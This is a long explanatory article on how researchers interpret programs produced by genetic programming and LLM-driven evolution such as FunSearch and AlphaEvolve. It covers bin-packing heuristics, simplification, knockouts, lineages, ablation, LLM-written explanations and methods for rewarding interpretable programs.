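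Calculating the rule's scores reveals more than this verdict suggests. For an item of size 40, an exact fit scores 23.5, a leftover of 1 scores 5.4 and an empty bin scores 3.10. Every leftover from 2 to 26 scores less than the empty bin, and every leftover from 27 to 59 scores slightly more. So the rule accepts a very tight fit or a roomy one and avoids everything in between, as c12 does. The upper threshold isn't written in this code either, and it changes with the item's size, falling from 27 to 13 for an item of size 30.

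The comments are less helpful. The item goes to the bin with the highest score, so adding the extra 0.5 favours bins with a lot of room. One comment wrongly describes the term containing it as a way to penalise large bins.

### Replacing the rules with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote their own family of rules with two adjustable thresholds, a and b. If an item would leave at most a units free in some bin, it goes into the bin it fits most tightly. Otherwise it goes into a bin that would have at least b units left, chosen by a standard rule such as FirstFit or WorstFit. If there is no such bin, it goes into a new one. They call the two main versions ab-FirstFit and ab-WorstFit.

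| Item sizes | Replacement | a | b | Average gain over the evolved rules | Average gain over BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 20 to 100 | ab-FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% over c12 | 2.71% |
| Weibull | ab-WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH | 3.39% |

Several other pairs of thresholds did about as well. Herrmann and Pallez say that all their experiments, including the search for good thresholds, can run in a few minutes on a laptop, while the evolved rules took thousands or even millions of LLM queries.

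The margins over the evolved rules don't mean much by themselves. A Weibull list of 5,000 items fills roughly 2,000 bins, so a gain of 0.12% saves two or three bins. The comparison with c12 is also a little unfair, because c12 evolved on lists of 120 items, whereas Herrmann and Pallez measured its 2.0% gain on lists of 500. Some of the 0.71% could come from choosing thresholds that suit longer lists.

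Such simple rules do at least as well as the evolved ones. This result matters more because people can adapt a simple rule to a new problem. In their talk, Herrmann and Pallez suggested setting a to a third of the smallest item's size and b to one more than its size. For items between 20 and 100, this gives about 7 and 21, the thresholds in c12. If the smallest item were 30 instead, anyone could work out that the thresholds should be 10 and 31, but it is not at all clear how to change c14.

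### How much the evolved rules helped

Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find one. That matters because BestFit is hard to beat without some idea of where it goes wrong. They also accept that their study seems to follow the process the FunSearch team recommended, in which the search produces a program and researchers examine it for interesting features.

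Their rules probably owe more to c12 than they acknowledge. They write that the patterns they found were not explicit in the evolved code and emerged from studying its behaviour. That is true of c14, but the limits of 7 and 21 appear directly in c12's conditions, and the two-threshold family generalises them. They gave the evolved code more credit in their talk, where a concluding slide called the evolved rules "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable".

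However, researchers could learn that a better rule existed without an LLM or even program code. Seven years before FunSearch, *CHAMP* (Asta, Özcan and Parkes, 2016) evolved rules for the same bins and item sizes as c12. Herrmann and Pallez missed this study, as they say they know of no earlier research on evenly spread sizes with a minimum above zero.

Asta and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve a table of scores, one for each combination of item size and free space. On lists of 100,000 items, their best table filled bins to 97.88% of capacity on average, compared with 95.82% for BestFit. It therefore used about 2.1% fewer bins, which is close to c12's gain on its shorter lists.

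The tables looked irregular, but Asta and colleagues could see a pattern in one of them, which was for a smaller problem with bins of 20 units and items of size 5 to 10. Leaving 1 to 4 units in a bin wastes them, because no item is small enough to fit. The search had scored most placements that left 1 to 4 units so low that the program would never choose them. The search still allowed a few, and performance became much worse when the researchers ruled those out too.

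So they had found a version of c12's strategy by inspecting a table. Their experiment also suggests that c12 accepts a leftover of up to 7 units, which it can never use, because requiring perfect fits would keep too many bins open.

### A symmetry that the code did reveal

The best evidence that reading evolved code is useful comes from another FunSearch problem. An admissible set is a set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that meets certain conditions. Mathematicians use these sets to combine small cap sets into large ones. A good admissible set gives a lower bound on the cap set capacity, which measures how quickly the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a program that builds a full-size admissible set from strings of length 12, which raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

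They then read the program to find out what it did. It loops over a string's 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, but uses only the remainder of each position number after division by 4. It also compares each entry only with those four or eight places earlier, wrapping around at the start of the string. So positions 0, 4 and 8 form a group, as do 1, 5 and 9, and so on. Rotating the entries within a group doesn't change the string's score.

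Romera-Paredes and colleagues also evolved the program further to make this pattern easier to see. As they explain in their supplement, the new fitness function included a small penalty for each string that scored highly but did not end up in the set. They hoped the scores would then describe the set more directly. The new program was longer, but its regularities were clearer.

From reading the code, the researchers hypothesized that the set was symmetric, but they still had to check. As with cap sets, the program skips any string that would violate the conditions, however high its score, and this could have broken the symmetry. They tested the finished set and found that it was symmetric.

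They then guessed that large symmetric sets also exist for longer strings and restricted the search to those. There are about 282 billion strings of length 24, but a symmetric set needs only seven patterns for each of the eight groups, which gives fewer than six million combinations. The restricted search raised the lower bound to 2.2202, a large improvement by the standards of the previous 20 years, though still far from the best upper bound of 2.756.

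They had similar success with the 512-point cap set. The evolved function checks whether three pairs of coordinates match, and the researchers suspected that these matches mattered. They also looked at the points in the order the program had added them, and found that the first 128 were exactly the points with no zeros and at least two matching pairs. After analyzing the other points, they wrote a description of the whole set that doesn't need the evolved function.

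### What readable code provides

The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, and explain that they are easier to understand than a list of numbers. This is clearly true for admissible sets, since a few lines of code generate their largest set, which has more than 200,000 strings. But in bin packing, the obvious alternative is BestFit, and c14 is much harder to understand than BestFit, which takes one sentence to explain.

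Some of the readability also comes from human editing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments before they published the programs, so the published versions are probably easier to read than what the search produced.

Readable code also explains less when a program's success depends on its inputs. A careful reader can find the symmetry in the admissible-set program by seeing which inputs the code handles in the same way. But c12 beats BestFit partly because no item is smaller than 20 and many items are still to come, and a reader could not learn either fact from c12's code alone.

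Readable code still lets a person trace any single decision by hand, find conditions that never matter and get ideas about what to test. For c12, reading the code and knowing the item sizes are enough to explain why the rule works. For c14, a person can calculate every score correctly and still not notice that the rule has a threshold near 20.

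## How do researchers work out what an evolved program does?

Herrmann and Pallez could not explain c14 by reading its code, so they compared its decisions with those of a rule they already understood. Other methods start from the program itself. Researchers can remove code that does nothing, look for pieces that recur in other programs, disable parts to see what breaks, examine the program's ancestors, or ask a language model for an explanation. All of these methods can mislead, but a researcher who knows how a method can go wrong can often catch the error with a second method.

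### Removing code that has no effect

Most analyses begin by making the program smaller. The safest way is algebraic rewriting, which applies rules that hold for every input. Take the 15-node program from earlier:

n + (n − n) × (3 × n − n × (n − 2))

One rule turns x − x into 0, another turns 0 times anything into 0, and a third turns x + 0 into x. Together they reduce the program to n.

Wolfson and colleagues cleaned up their 35 evolved binary searches in this way. For example, they replaced a check that a value equals itself with "true", then replaced any if-statement whose condition was "true" with the branch that always runs. The programs had between 42 and 244 nodes before the clean-up and between 17 and 175 after. The researchers found the smallest quite easy to understand, but the largest were still hard even to follow.

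Rewriting needs no test data, but it only removes what its rules cover. One of the cleaned-up programs checks whether the number being sought is larger than the current entry and, if it isn't, repeats the check. The second check can never succeed, but a rule that applies to one expression at a time won't remove it. Adding rules helps only up to a point, because no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether two programs always behave the same.

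Banzhaf and Bakurov instead simplify a program by comparing the outputs of its subtrees, which the evaluator already calculates on every training case when it scores the tree. Their method finds the largest subtree whose outputs match those of a smaller one in the same tree, replaces it with the smallest match, and repeats until no matches are left. It can find, without a rule, that x + x + x in one branch gives the same outputs as 3 × x in another. They call the result the phenotype, a term from biology, because it is the part of the program that determines its behaviour.

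They tested the method on programs that predict quantities such as the strength of concrete. The exact phenotypes were two to three times smaller than the original programs. They also extracted approximate phenotypes, in which two subtrees count as a match if their outputs are close. At the 10% setting, the method measures the difference between every pair of subtrees and treats the closest 10% of pairs as matches. Settings from 2.5% to 20% made the programs 10 to 20 times smaller.

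The approximate versions are much less useful than they appear from these figures. Their average error across the population was lower than the originals', but the best programs, the ones people usually want to understand, got worse. In one example, the exact method removed a branch that was always multiplied by zero, and the 2.5% setting gave the same result. The rougher settings reduced the whole program to a single node, which is easy to understand but gives little information about how the original worked.

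Even an exact phenotype is guaranteed to match the original program only on the training cases. The longer league formula contains n × (n − 1) as a subtree and gives the same answers as that subtree for the four counted leagues, so the method would replace the whole formula with n × (n − 1). If the original stayed in use, anyone who studied the simplified version would trust the original, which fails for larger leagues.

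Simplification can also break a correct program. The odd instruction in the 14-node binary search matters in only one situation. If the tests never included that situation, deleting the instruction would leave every test output unchanged, but the program would then fail on some lists. Such rare cases are easy to get wrong. Seven of the 50 runs by Wolfson and colleagues ended with programs that found 99.96% of the numbers in the final test and usually failed only on the first or last number in a list.

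It is sensible to run both versions on new inputs, including extreme ones, and to use the version that people have studied. A smaller program isn't always clearer. For example, c14 was short to begin with and still took several experiments to explain. *Simplification of genetic programs*, a survey, nevertheless found that size is the measure of complexity researchers discuss most.

### Finding parts that recur

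If a piece of code does something essential, similar pieces should turn up in programs that evolved separately. Wolfson and colleagues used this idea to examine their 35 binary searches for "semantic building blocks", their term for pieces of code whose task is crucial to the program's success.

Separate runs rarely produce identical code, so the researchers needed a way to measure how similar two expressions are. They gave each pair a distance from 0, for the same behaviour, to 1, for no sign of similarity. The distance is based on the edits needed to turn one expression's tree into the other's, with each edit weighted by how much it is likely to change behaviour. For example, the distance between an if-statement and a plain instruction is the average of the distances from that instruction to the statement's two branches, as if each branch ran half the time.

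The repeated check described above comes from a 23-node expression, which the measure matched with a 7-node expression from another program. If the number is larger than the current entry, both expressions move the lower end of the search range to the middle, so the distance between these branches is 0. Otherwise, the short expression does nothing, while the long one changes something only if three nested checks come out in one particular way. If each check is treated as a coin flip, that happens in one case out of eight, so the distance between these branches is 1/8. The overall distance is the average of 0 and 1/8, which is 0.0625.

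The two expressions behave identically because the nested checks all repeat the condition that has just failed. The measure doesn't account for this context, but it still puts the two close enough together for a person to notice.

The researchers then looked for groups of expressions, with at most one from each program, in which every pair was at most 0.3 apart. They describe three groups, each with members from six or seven of the 35 programs. In one group, the code lowers the upper end of the search range when the number is smaller than the current entry, a standard step in binary search. In another, the code computes the middle of the range and then does the same. That group includes a tangled 41-node expression equivalent to a 20-node expression from a different program, so a reader could study the shorter one instead.

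The remaining group explains the odd instruction. Its members move to the middle of the range unless the current entry is already the right one. In the programs where this code runs, the previous pass has just moved to the upper end of the range, so the two steps together check the upper entry before going back to the middle. This handles the case in which only two entries remain.

Recurrence is only a hint that code matters. Two of the expressions in this last group were in code that never runs, and crossover may have carried them there from programs that used them. For any given group, most of the 35 programs succeeded without a close match. The method needs many successful runs, which took about two days each on average in this study, and a person still has to work out what each group is for.

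The method would probably be less reliable for LLM-driven evolution. If the same LLM writes the code in every run, a piece may recur because it was common in the LLM's training data and not because the task requires it.

### Disabling one instruction at a time

Researchers can test more directly whether a part matters by disabling it and running the program again. Biologists do this with genes and call it a knockout. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used knockouts in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how digital organisms in Avida evolved a difficult ability.

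Each population started from a program of 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Programs earned extra running time, which let them copy themselves faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs a 0 only when both inputs are 1. The reward for a function doubled with each extra NAND it required. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and it takes at least five NANDs, more than any other function.

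EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, and in none of 50 when only EQU was. The populations in the second experiment produced more distinct programs, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million in the first, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the result. Removing the reward for one or two simpler functions made little difference, as EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. Evolving EQU thus required some simpler functions to build on, but no particular function was essential.

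In one population that the researchers studied closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, and 35 of the 60 replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Most of the code behind EQU was therefore already useful for something else, and without rewards for the simpler functions, selection would not have favored preserving it.

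Knocking out an instruction can show that a program needs it, but not what the instruction does. Knockouts can also miss instructions that matter. In knockout tests, one evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write by hand needed 19. They looked more closely and found that the evolved program was partly redundant, so some of its instructions could compensate for the loss of others.

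Suppose a program calculates n × (n − 1) twice and returns the larger result. Replacing either copy with zero changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though replacing both breaks the program. Lenski and colleagues therefore treat their counts as minimum estimates. Thompson avoided this problem with his circuit by leaving each unneeded cell disabled while he tested the next. But when two copies are interchangeable, this procedure identifies whichever one it tests last as essential.

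### Going back through the ancestors

Avida also records a program's lineage, the chain of ancestors from the starting program to the evolved one. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the most common program at the end was 344 mutation steps from the starting program, and EQU had first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 improved fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 reduced it.

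Most of the harmful mutations did little damage, but the one at step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. The harmful mutation might have come before such a valuable one by chance, or EQU might have depended on it. To find out, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation was essential. Two other populations also had a seriously harmful mutation that turned out to be essential to EQU.

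A lineage gives the order of events, but it takes an experiment like this to show which events mattered. A short lineage is easier to study, and lineages in LLM-driven evolution are usually short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs, each with 100 rounds of edits, from four LLM-driven systems. The best program was typically six steps from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. A person could read every edit in a chain that short, although an LLM can rewrite much of the program in a single step.

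The rest of the search history is less informative. About 30% of the lines the LLMs added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also had an LLM sort every edit into nine types, and its labels matched a person's exactly for 74.5% of 200 sampled edits. The most common type was changing numerical settings. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it faster or added an outside library were more likely to raise the score, though the labels for the library edits were unreliable.

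To tell whether a run's improvement came from new ideas or better settings, researchers take a program from the middle of the run, keep its structure fixed, and use a standard optimisation method to adjust its numbers over 24 evaluations. If this achieves most of the run's final improvement, the later changes to the structure can't have been essential.

The system in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) keeps a record of this kind automatically. After each evaluation, it compares the new program with its parent, lists the functions and constants that changed, and records how each measurement moved. When the search stalls, it also compares programs with the run's initial program. Lin, Nian and Fang preferred this to having an LLM describe each edit, which they call "expensive and hard to trust".

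The researchers built the record to help the LLM choose its next edit. For programs that rank search results, the search produced final programs that scored 7.2% higher with the record than without it, partly because the record also gave the LLM more measurements to work with. People could also use the record to see when a program gained an ability. But it links each change in score only to the whole edit. If an edit changes a function and a constant and the score rises by 3 points, the record can't show whether one change added 5 points while the other subtracted 2.

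### Measuring what each component is worth

Ablation extends the idea of a knockout to larger components. Researchers remove or replace a whole component and measure how much the score changes. The program must divide into components, so the method suits LLM-written code better than most evolved trees.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used it on a program from their system CacheCraft. When an LLM reads a prompt, it stores data about each token (a word or piece of a word) so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every token it writes. This store, the KV cache, becomes very large for long prompts, so CacheCraft evolves programs that decide which tokens' data to discard.

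The final program's scoring rule estimates each token's importance from three measures of attention, which is how strongly the LLM draws on that token when it processes others. Its selection step then keeps or discards tokens in chunks of 20. The researchers tested three combinations on a benchmark that mostly requires finding information in long texts. The programs discarded 88% of the cache. With nothing discarded, the LLM scores about 96 on the benchmark.

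| Scoring rule | Selection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Single tokens | 17.4 |
| New | Chunks | 84.6 |
| New | Single tokens | 84.7 |

Poudel and colleagues conclude that the new scoring rule contributed 67.2 points and the chunks about 0.1. The result for chunks is convincing for this program, because the last two rows differ only in how they select tokens, and the program did slightly better without chunks. The 67.2 figure comes from the first two rows, which differ in both the scoring rule and the use of chunks. The first and last rows differ only in the scoring rule, and the gap between them is almost the same, at 67.3 points.

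The table leaves out a fourth combination, the old scoring rule with chunks. Chunks average the scores of neighbouring tokens, which might help a less accurate rule much more, so the table can't show that chunks are unimportant in general.

The old scoring rule is also a very weak baseline. It came from an early stage of the project, when the programs discarded only 12% of the cache. In another experiment, the researchers started from the old rule and evolved programs that discarded 83%. None of these programs used any of the three new measures, but one scored 68.2 on the test used in the table after the researchers fixed a bug in its selection step. So a program could gain about 51 of the 67 points without the new measures. This took some luck, since another program scored only 27.0.

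The researchers also removed individual measures from the new rule, this time discarding 83% of the cache. Removing the measure of attention to a token's neighbours lowered performance by 3.20 points, and removing another measure lowered it by 0.22. Removing both lowered it by 3.74, slightly more than the sum of the two separate losses, which suggests that each measure partly makes up for the absence of the other. This is a mild form of the redundancy that hid some of the instructions in Avida.

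To see what evolution contributed, one has to look at the program's lineage, because neither ablation shows it. The final run started from a program that scored about 91.2 and already used the same three measures, which the researchers had chosen after reviewing earlier methods. Evolution adjusted the weights and added about 0.2 points. A reader who saw only the gain of 67 points could easily credit evolution with choices that people had made.

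### Explanations written by language models

The methods described so far produce lists of parts and their effects, which a person still has to turn into an explanation. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) uses an LLM for this step. The system evolves factory scheduling rules that assign each job to a machine and choose which job each machine does next. Before the run, ChatGPT analyzes good existing rules and writes new ones for the starting population. Afterwards, it turns the best evolved rule into a plain-language report.

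Xu and colleagues say they assessed the explanations qualitatively for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the underlying logic, but they report no ratings, user study or test of whether an explanation matches what a rule does. They print one sample, in which ChatGPT describes several existing rules, and readers can check some of its statements against those rules.

According to the sample, one rule works by "using slack and transport times". Slack is the spare time a job has before it is due. The rule contains the transport time but not the slack or the due date.

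Another rule supposedly balances waiting time, job weight and remaining work. The only waiting time in this rule is how long the machine has been idle, and it appears in only one part, which takes the smaller of two values:

(idle time − job weight) × (a positive number)

(a quantity) × (queue length − queue length)

The second value is always zero, so this part is zero unless the idle time is less than the job's weight. Weights in these experiments are 1, 2 or 4. The rule can therefore distinguish a machine that has just become free from one that has been idle for a while, but idle times of 5 and 500 have the same effect. The explanation omits this. Algebraic rewriting would have replaced the second value with zero and made the pattern much easier to see.

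Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM may introduce inaccuracies, and one sample can't show how common they are. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) presents a way to measure this for formulas a program had fitted to data. One LLM describes the formula in words, and a second LLM tries to reconstruct the formula from the description alone. The researchers then compare the two formulas on 200 inputs. The explanation passes if their outputs never differ by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the values the original formula was meant to predict.

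The first description covers only the overall trend. If it fails, the explaining LLM tries again in more detail, through five levels that end with a full account of every term. Explanations passed in 84.0% of 250 runs, and 57.2% of the runs succeeded within the first two levels. On the hardest dataset, only 62% passed. Both roles used the same small model, Llama 3 8B, and the formulas had just 3 to 17 nodes, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method works on large evolved programs or with stronger models.

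An explanation can also pass even if the formula it describes fits the data poorly. On one dataset, the formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variation, but 90% of the explanations passed. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this desirable, and they are right, because a person deciding whether to trust a bad formula needs an accurate account of it.

The test has weaknesses, however. When the second LLM gets the formula wrong, it is told how large its error was and can try again, so some passes may depend partly on that hint. A failure could equally be caused by the second LLM. Most of the variation in how much detail was needed also came from the LLMs rather than from differences between formulas.

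An explanation can also pass the test by simply restating the formula. At the second level, the LLM is supposed to name each term and say whether it raises or lowers the result. That isn't enough to recover a coefficient to within 2%, so many of the successful descriptions probably included the numbers. A description of c14 that restated its formula term by term could pass without mentioning the threshold near 20, which is what a person would most want to know. Mayrhuber and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether their explanations help people who have to use the formulas.

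## Can evolution be made to produce programs that people understand?

Analyzing a finished program is slow, so researchers have also tried to make the search produce clearer programs. Most reward short programs, because a computer can count a program's nodes but cannot directly measure how well people understand it. Others restrict the form a program may take, or ask people which programs they find clear.

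### Charging programs for their length

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the score:

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × length

Here higher fitness is better, and c is the amount of fitness a program must gain to justify one more node. Researchers call this penalty parsimony pressure, and c is hard to choose. Take the earlier population, half with 5 nodes and half with 15, and suppose the small programs have a fitness of 8 and the large ones 12. If selection picks programs in proportion to their fitness, the expected mean size again rises from 10 nodes to 11. Setting c to 0.1 barely helps, because the mean still rises to about 10.8. Setting it to 1 gives the small programs an adjusted fitness of 3 and the large ones −3, so the search would lose all its best programs.

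In 2008, Poli and McPhee used their equation for program size to calculate c from the population itself. Their method is called covariant parsimony pressure:

c = covariance of length and fitness ÷ variance of length

The covariance measures how strongly length and fitness rise together. Every program in the example is 5 nodes from the mean length and 2 points from the mean fitness, in the same direction, so the covariance is 5 × 2 = 10. The variance of length is 5 × 5 = 25, so c is 10 / 25 = 0.4. The small programs have an adjusted fitness of 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 6, and the large ones have 12 − 0.4 × 15 = 6. Selection therefore picks both equally often, and the expected mean length stays at 10. The computer recalculates c in every generation because the relationship between length and fitness changes.

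In this example, the penalty keeps program size stable by cancelling the whole advantage of the larger programs. Real populations are more varied, so a large program that is much better than others of its length keeps an advantage after the penalty, while one that has grown without improving does not. The calculation is exact only when selection is proportional to fitness, so it is an approximation for tournament selection.

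### Keeping every good trade-off

Two-objective search avoids the choice of c by never combining accuracy and size into one number. It says that one program beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The search then favours programs that no other program beats. Here are some candidates for the football league problem:

| Program | Nodes | Total error | A program that beats it |
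|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 12 | None |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | n |
| n × n | 3 | 10 | None |
| n − 1 | 3 | 14 | n |
| n × (n − 1) | 5 | 0 | None |
| n × (n − 2) | 5 | 10 | n × n |
| n × (n − 1) + (n − 1) × (n − 2) × (n − 3) × (n − 4) | 21 | 0 | n × (n − 1) |

The programs n, n × n and n × (n − 1) survive. The user sees all three at the end of the run and decides how much added accuracy justifies an extra node, which is easy in this case.

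Adding size as an objective removes the faulty 21-node formula, which the error score alone can't do. This won't always work, since the shortest program that fits the data is sometimes the wrong one. The method also has to keep n, a poor formula, because no other formula is as small. Much of a run can therefore go to programs that are too simple to be useful.

### Restricting the form of programs

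A designer can also rule out confusing programs directly. A grammar allows only certain combinations of parts. Types label each value so that, for example, an if-statement accepts only a true-or-false value as its condition. Units of measurement work like more detailed types. They let a program add minutes to minutes but not to a patient's place in the queue, which would be meaningless even though a computer can add the two numbers.

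In *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evolved rules that set appointment times at a clinic. Earlier methods either discouraged unit errors, which left some in the final rules, or banned them, which made it hard for the search to get from one good rule to another. Zhang and colleagues let crossover and mutation introduce unit errors, then repaired each program with the smallest possible change. An optimisation procedure chooses which nodes to replace, with a smaller penalty for replacing nodes deeper in the tree.

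Suppose part of a rule must give a time and evolution has produced V + i, where V is the standard deviation of consultation lengths in minutes and i is the patient's number. Changing the addition to a multiplication would fix the units but carry a penalty of 1, because the addition is at the top of the tree. Replacing i carries a penalty of only ½. The procedure would therefore replace i with a time, such as the mean consultation length M, giving V + M. This has the correct units but no longer depends on which patient it is for.

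The researchers tested the methods on 24 simulated clinics. The cost in this table combines patients' waiting time with the doctor's idle time and overtime, so lower is better.

| Method | Units always correct? | Average cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genetic programming | No | 20.27 |
| Repair | Yes | 20.29 |
| Best method that discourages unit errors | No | 20.30 |
| Types | Yes | 20.67 |
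| Best hand-written rule | Yes | 20.82 |
| Grammar | Yes | 21.06 |

Repair clearly did better than the two methods that ban unit errors, and it matched ordinary genetic programming almost exactly. It added about ten seconds to a run. The repaired programs were somewhat larger than the ordinary ones, which offset some of the gain in clarity. In the researchers' own figures, the best hand-written rule had a lower cost than their rules in four of the 24 clinics, although they write that their rules beat the hand-written ones in every clinic.

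One of their best evolved rules is for a clinic with ten patients, numbered from 0 to 9, and a mean consultation of 21 minutes. After simplification, and with the numbers for that clinic filled in, it is

appointment time = (i − 0.1) × M + (the smaller of 0.02 × i² and 0.8, minus 0.2) × M

The 0.1 is the cost ratio, which sets how much the doctor's time matters compared with the patients'. Subtracting it from a patient's number is meaningless, but the unit check allows the subtraction because neither number has units.

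Zhang and colleagues mistakenly explain that the second part of the rule makes the gaps between appointments shorter than M for patients below number 4, because it is negative for them. A negative second part moves an appointment earlier, but the gap depends on how much that part changes from one patient to the next. The gaps are about 15, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 23, 21 and 21 minutes, so only the first is shorter than M. The researchers are right that the gaps grow and then shrink, as they do in the best schedules from earlier research. Yet the rule is short, has correct units and was simplified by experts, and they still misdescribed part of what it does.

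### Building programs from reusable parts

Evolution can divide programs into functions, as programmers do, if the representation allows it. In Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA*, each candidate program consists of several small trees. A tree can call any earlier tree as a function, and the last tree produces the answer. The underlying method, GP-GOMEA, identifies which positions in the trees depend on one another and copies them together from one program to another. It keeps a copy only if the program then performs at least as well as before.

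The researchers tested this on a formula that adds up eight copies of the same expression with different inputs. Four small trees explained 87% of the variation on average, compared with 82% for one large tree. Two small trees are enough to write the formula if one calls the other repeatedly, but they explained only 68%. Harrison and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit comes from having more room rather than from reuse. Results on real data for daily bike rentals are consistent with this. The best programs used their extra trees 3.7 times on average, but on average fewer than one of those uses repeated a tree already in use.

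They examine one of the bike-rental formulas in detail. If f is its reused part, the formula is

3414.75 + 3414.75 × f × sin(2 × temperature) + f × sin(2.62) − (humidity + holiday) × humidity

Harrison and colleagues argue that a reader has to understand f only once and can then apply that knowledge in both places. But one copy of f is multiplied by sin(2.62), which is about 0.5, and the other by a number in the thousands. At the two temperatures they plot, the copy multiplied by 0.5 contributes less than a four-thousandth as much as the other. Deleting it wouldn't noticeably change the predictions, so this example doesn't show that reuse saves a reader effort. The researchers say that no user study has yet confirmed that it does.

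In *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, Trujillo (2026) tries to avoid bloat by giving up evolution. The method borrows from a theory of human language in which the mind builds sentences by joining two things at a time. It starts with a collection of variables and operations and joins random pairs. Joining x and + gives the incomplete piece "x +", and joining that with y gives x + y. The method normally removes pieces from the collection once it has joined them, which limits how large an expression can become. It saves useful expressions for later rounds and simplifies the final result with algebra.

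One of the rules exists only for clarity. If the program joins cos to sin(x), it produces cos(x) instead of cos(sin(x)), because nested functions like this are hard to follow. But this means the program can't find formulas that contain them.

The method recovered the exact formula in 264 of 270 runs on nine standard test problems. These problems are easy in one respect, because none contains a constant that has to be fitted. On three other problems, the correct formula needed an operation that the program didn't have, such as a logarithm, and ordinary polynomials fitted the training data better than its typical results. So joining small pieces seems to work well when the designer knows which pieces are needed, but Trujillo has yet to show that it works on real data.

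### Does short mean understandable?

All of this relies on the designer's idea of what makes a program clear. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to measure it instead. Their online survey asked people to estimate a formula's output for given inputs, or to say how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it ever becomes negative. They received 334 responses. For each kind of formula, they multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and then fitted an equation to the results:

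score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings of one non-arithmetic operation directly inside another

Higher scores mean clearer formulas. The 21-node league formula has ten operations, all arithmetic, so it scores 79.1 − 4.2 − 5.0 = 69.9. The expression sin(cos(n)) has only three nodes, but both its operations are non-arithmetic and one is inside the other, so it scores 79.1 − 0.6 − 1.0 − 6.8 − 4.5 = 66.2.

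A penalty on length would strongly favor sin(cos(n)), but the survey suggests that people find it slightly harder. This seems right, as most people can multiply a few small numbers but have little idea what the sine of a cosine looks like. The equation is a rough guide because it explains only about half of the variation in the survey results and treats students, researchers and Reddit users as one group.

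It also counts only symbols. The main formula in c14, the bin-packing rule that took Herrmann and Pallez several experiments to explain, has 27 nodes when written with multiplications instead of powers. It scores 67.2, a little better than sin(cos(n)). Much of the difficulty in understanding c14 came from how the formula interacts with the list of bins and the sizes of the items, which a symbol count can't measure.

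Virgolin and colleagues then searched for formulas on 13 datasets, optimising both accuracy and this score, which is a better measure of clarity than length. At the same point on the trade-off between accuracy and clarity, the resulting formulas were as accurate as those from a search that minimised size instead, and sometimes significantly more accurate.

People also disagree about what is clear, and a single equation can't account for that. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), the user sees two formulas at a time while the search runs and clicks on the clearer one. A small neural network learns to predict these choices, and the search uses its predictions as the second objective. To avoid wasting clicks, the system shows the formulas for which the network's predictions are least certain.

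In tests with 61 participants, the network learned very different preferences for different people. Participants also tended to prefer formulas from this method to formulas from a search that used a general measure of clarity. But the network receives only six counts for each formula, such as its size and number of constants, so it can't learn that someone finds a formula clear because it matches what they know about the subject. The screen also showed each formula's size, which may have encouraged people to pick the smaller one. Choosing the clearer-looking formula is a judgement about readability, so the earlier survey, in which people had to predict what a formula would do, was a better test of interpretability.

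### Asking a language model for a general program

In LLM-driven evolution, the task the designer sets may affect whether people can understand the programs more than any penalty does. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's search mode when they wanted a good mathematical object and didn't care whether the program that found it was clear. Calling an LLM is slow and expensive compared with testing one object, but a single call can produce a search procedure that tests millions. A late procedure that makes tiny improvements to a nearly finished object might find nothing if it started from scratch, so a reader may need to study the whole series of procedures to explain the result.

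Generalizer mode asks for a single program that works for every size of the problem. This is like asking for a formula for the number of matches in a league of any size, instead of the number for twenty teams. Tricks that only work for particular sizes score badly on the others, so the best way to score well is to find a general pattern. The results aren't always simple, and the mathematicians had to simplify one of these constructions by hand before they could improve on it.

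Georgiev and colleagues wanted AlphaEvolve to produce interpretable programs that worked for many problem sizes. They got better results when they showed it the best earlier solutions for small sizes only, and they suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas. Small solutions are also more likely to be optimal, which probably makes the pattern easier to see. A large solution that is good but not optimal may contain irregularities from the search that found it.

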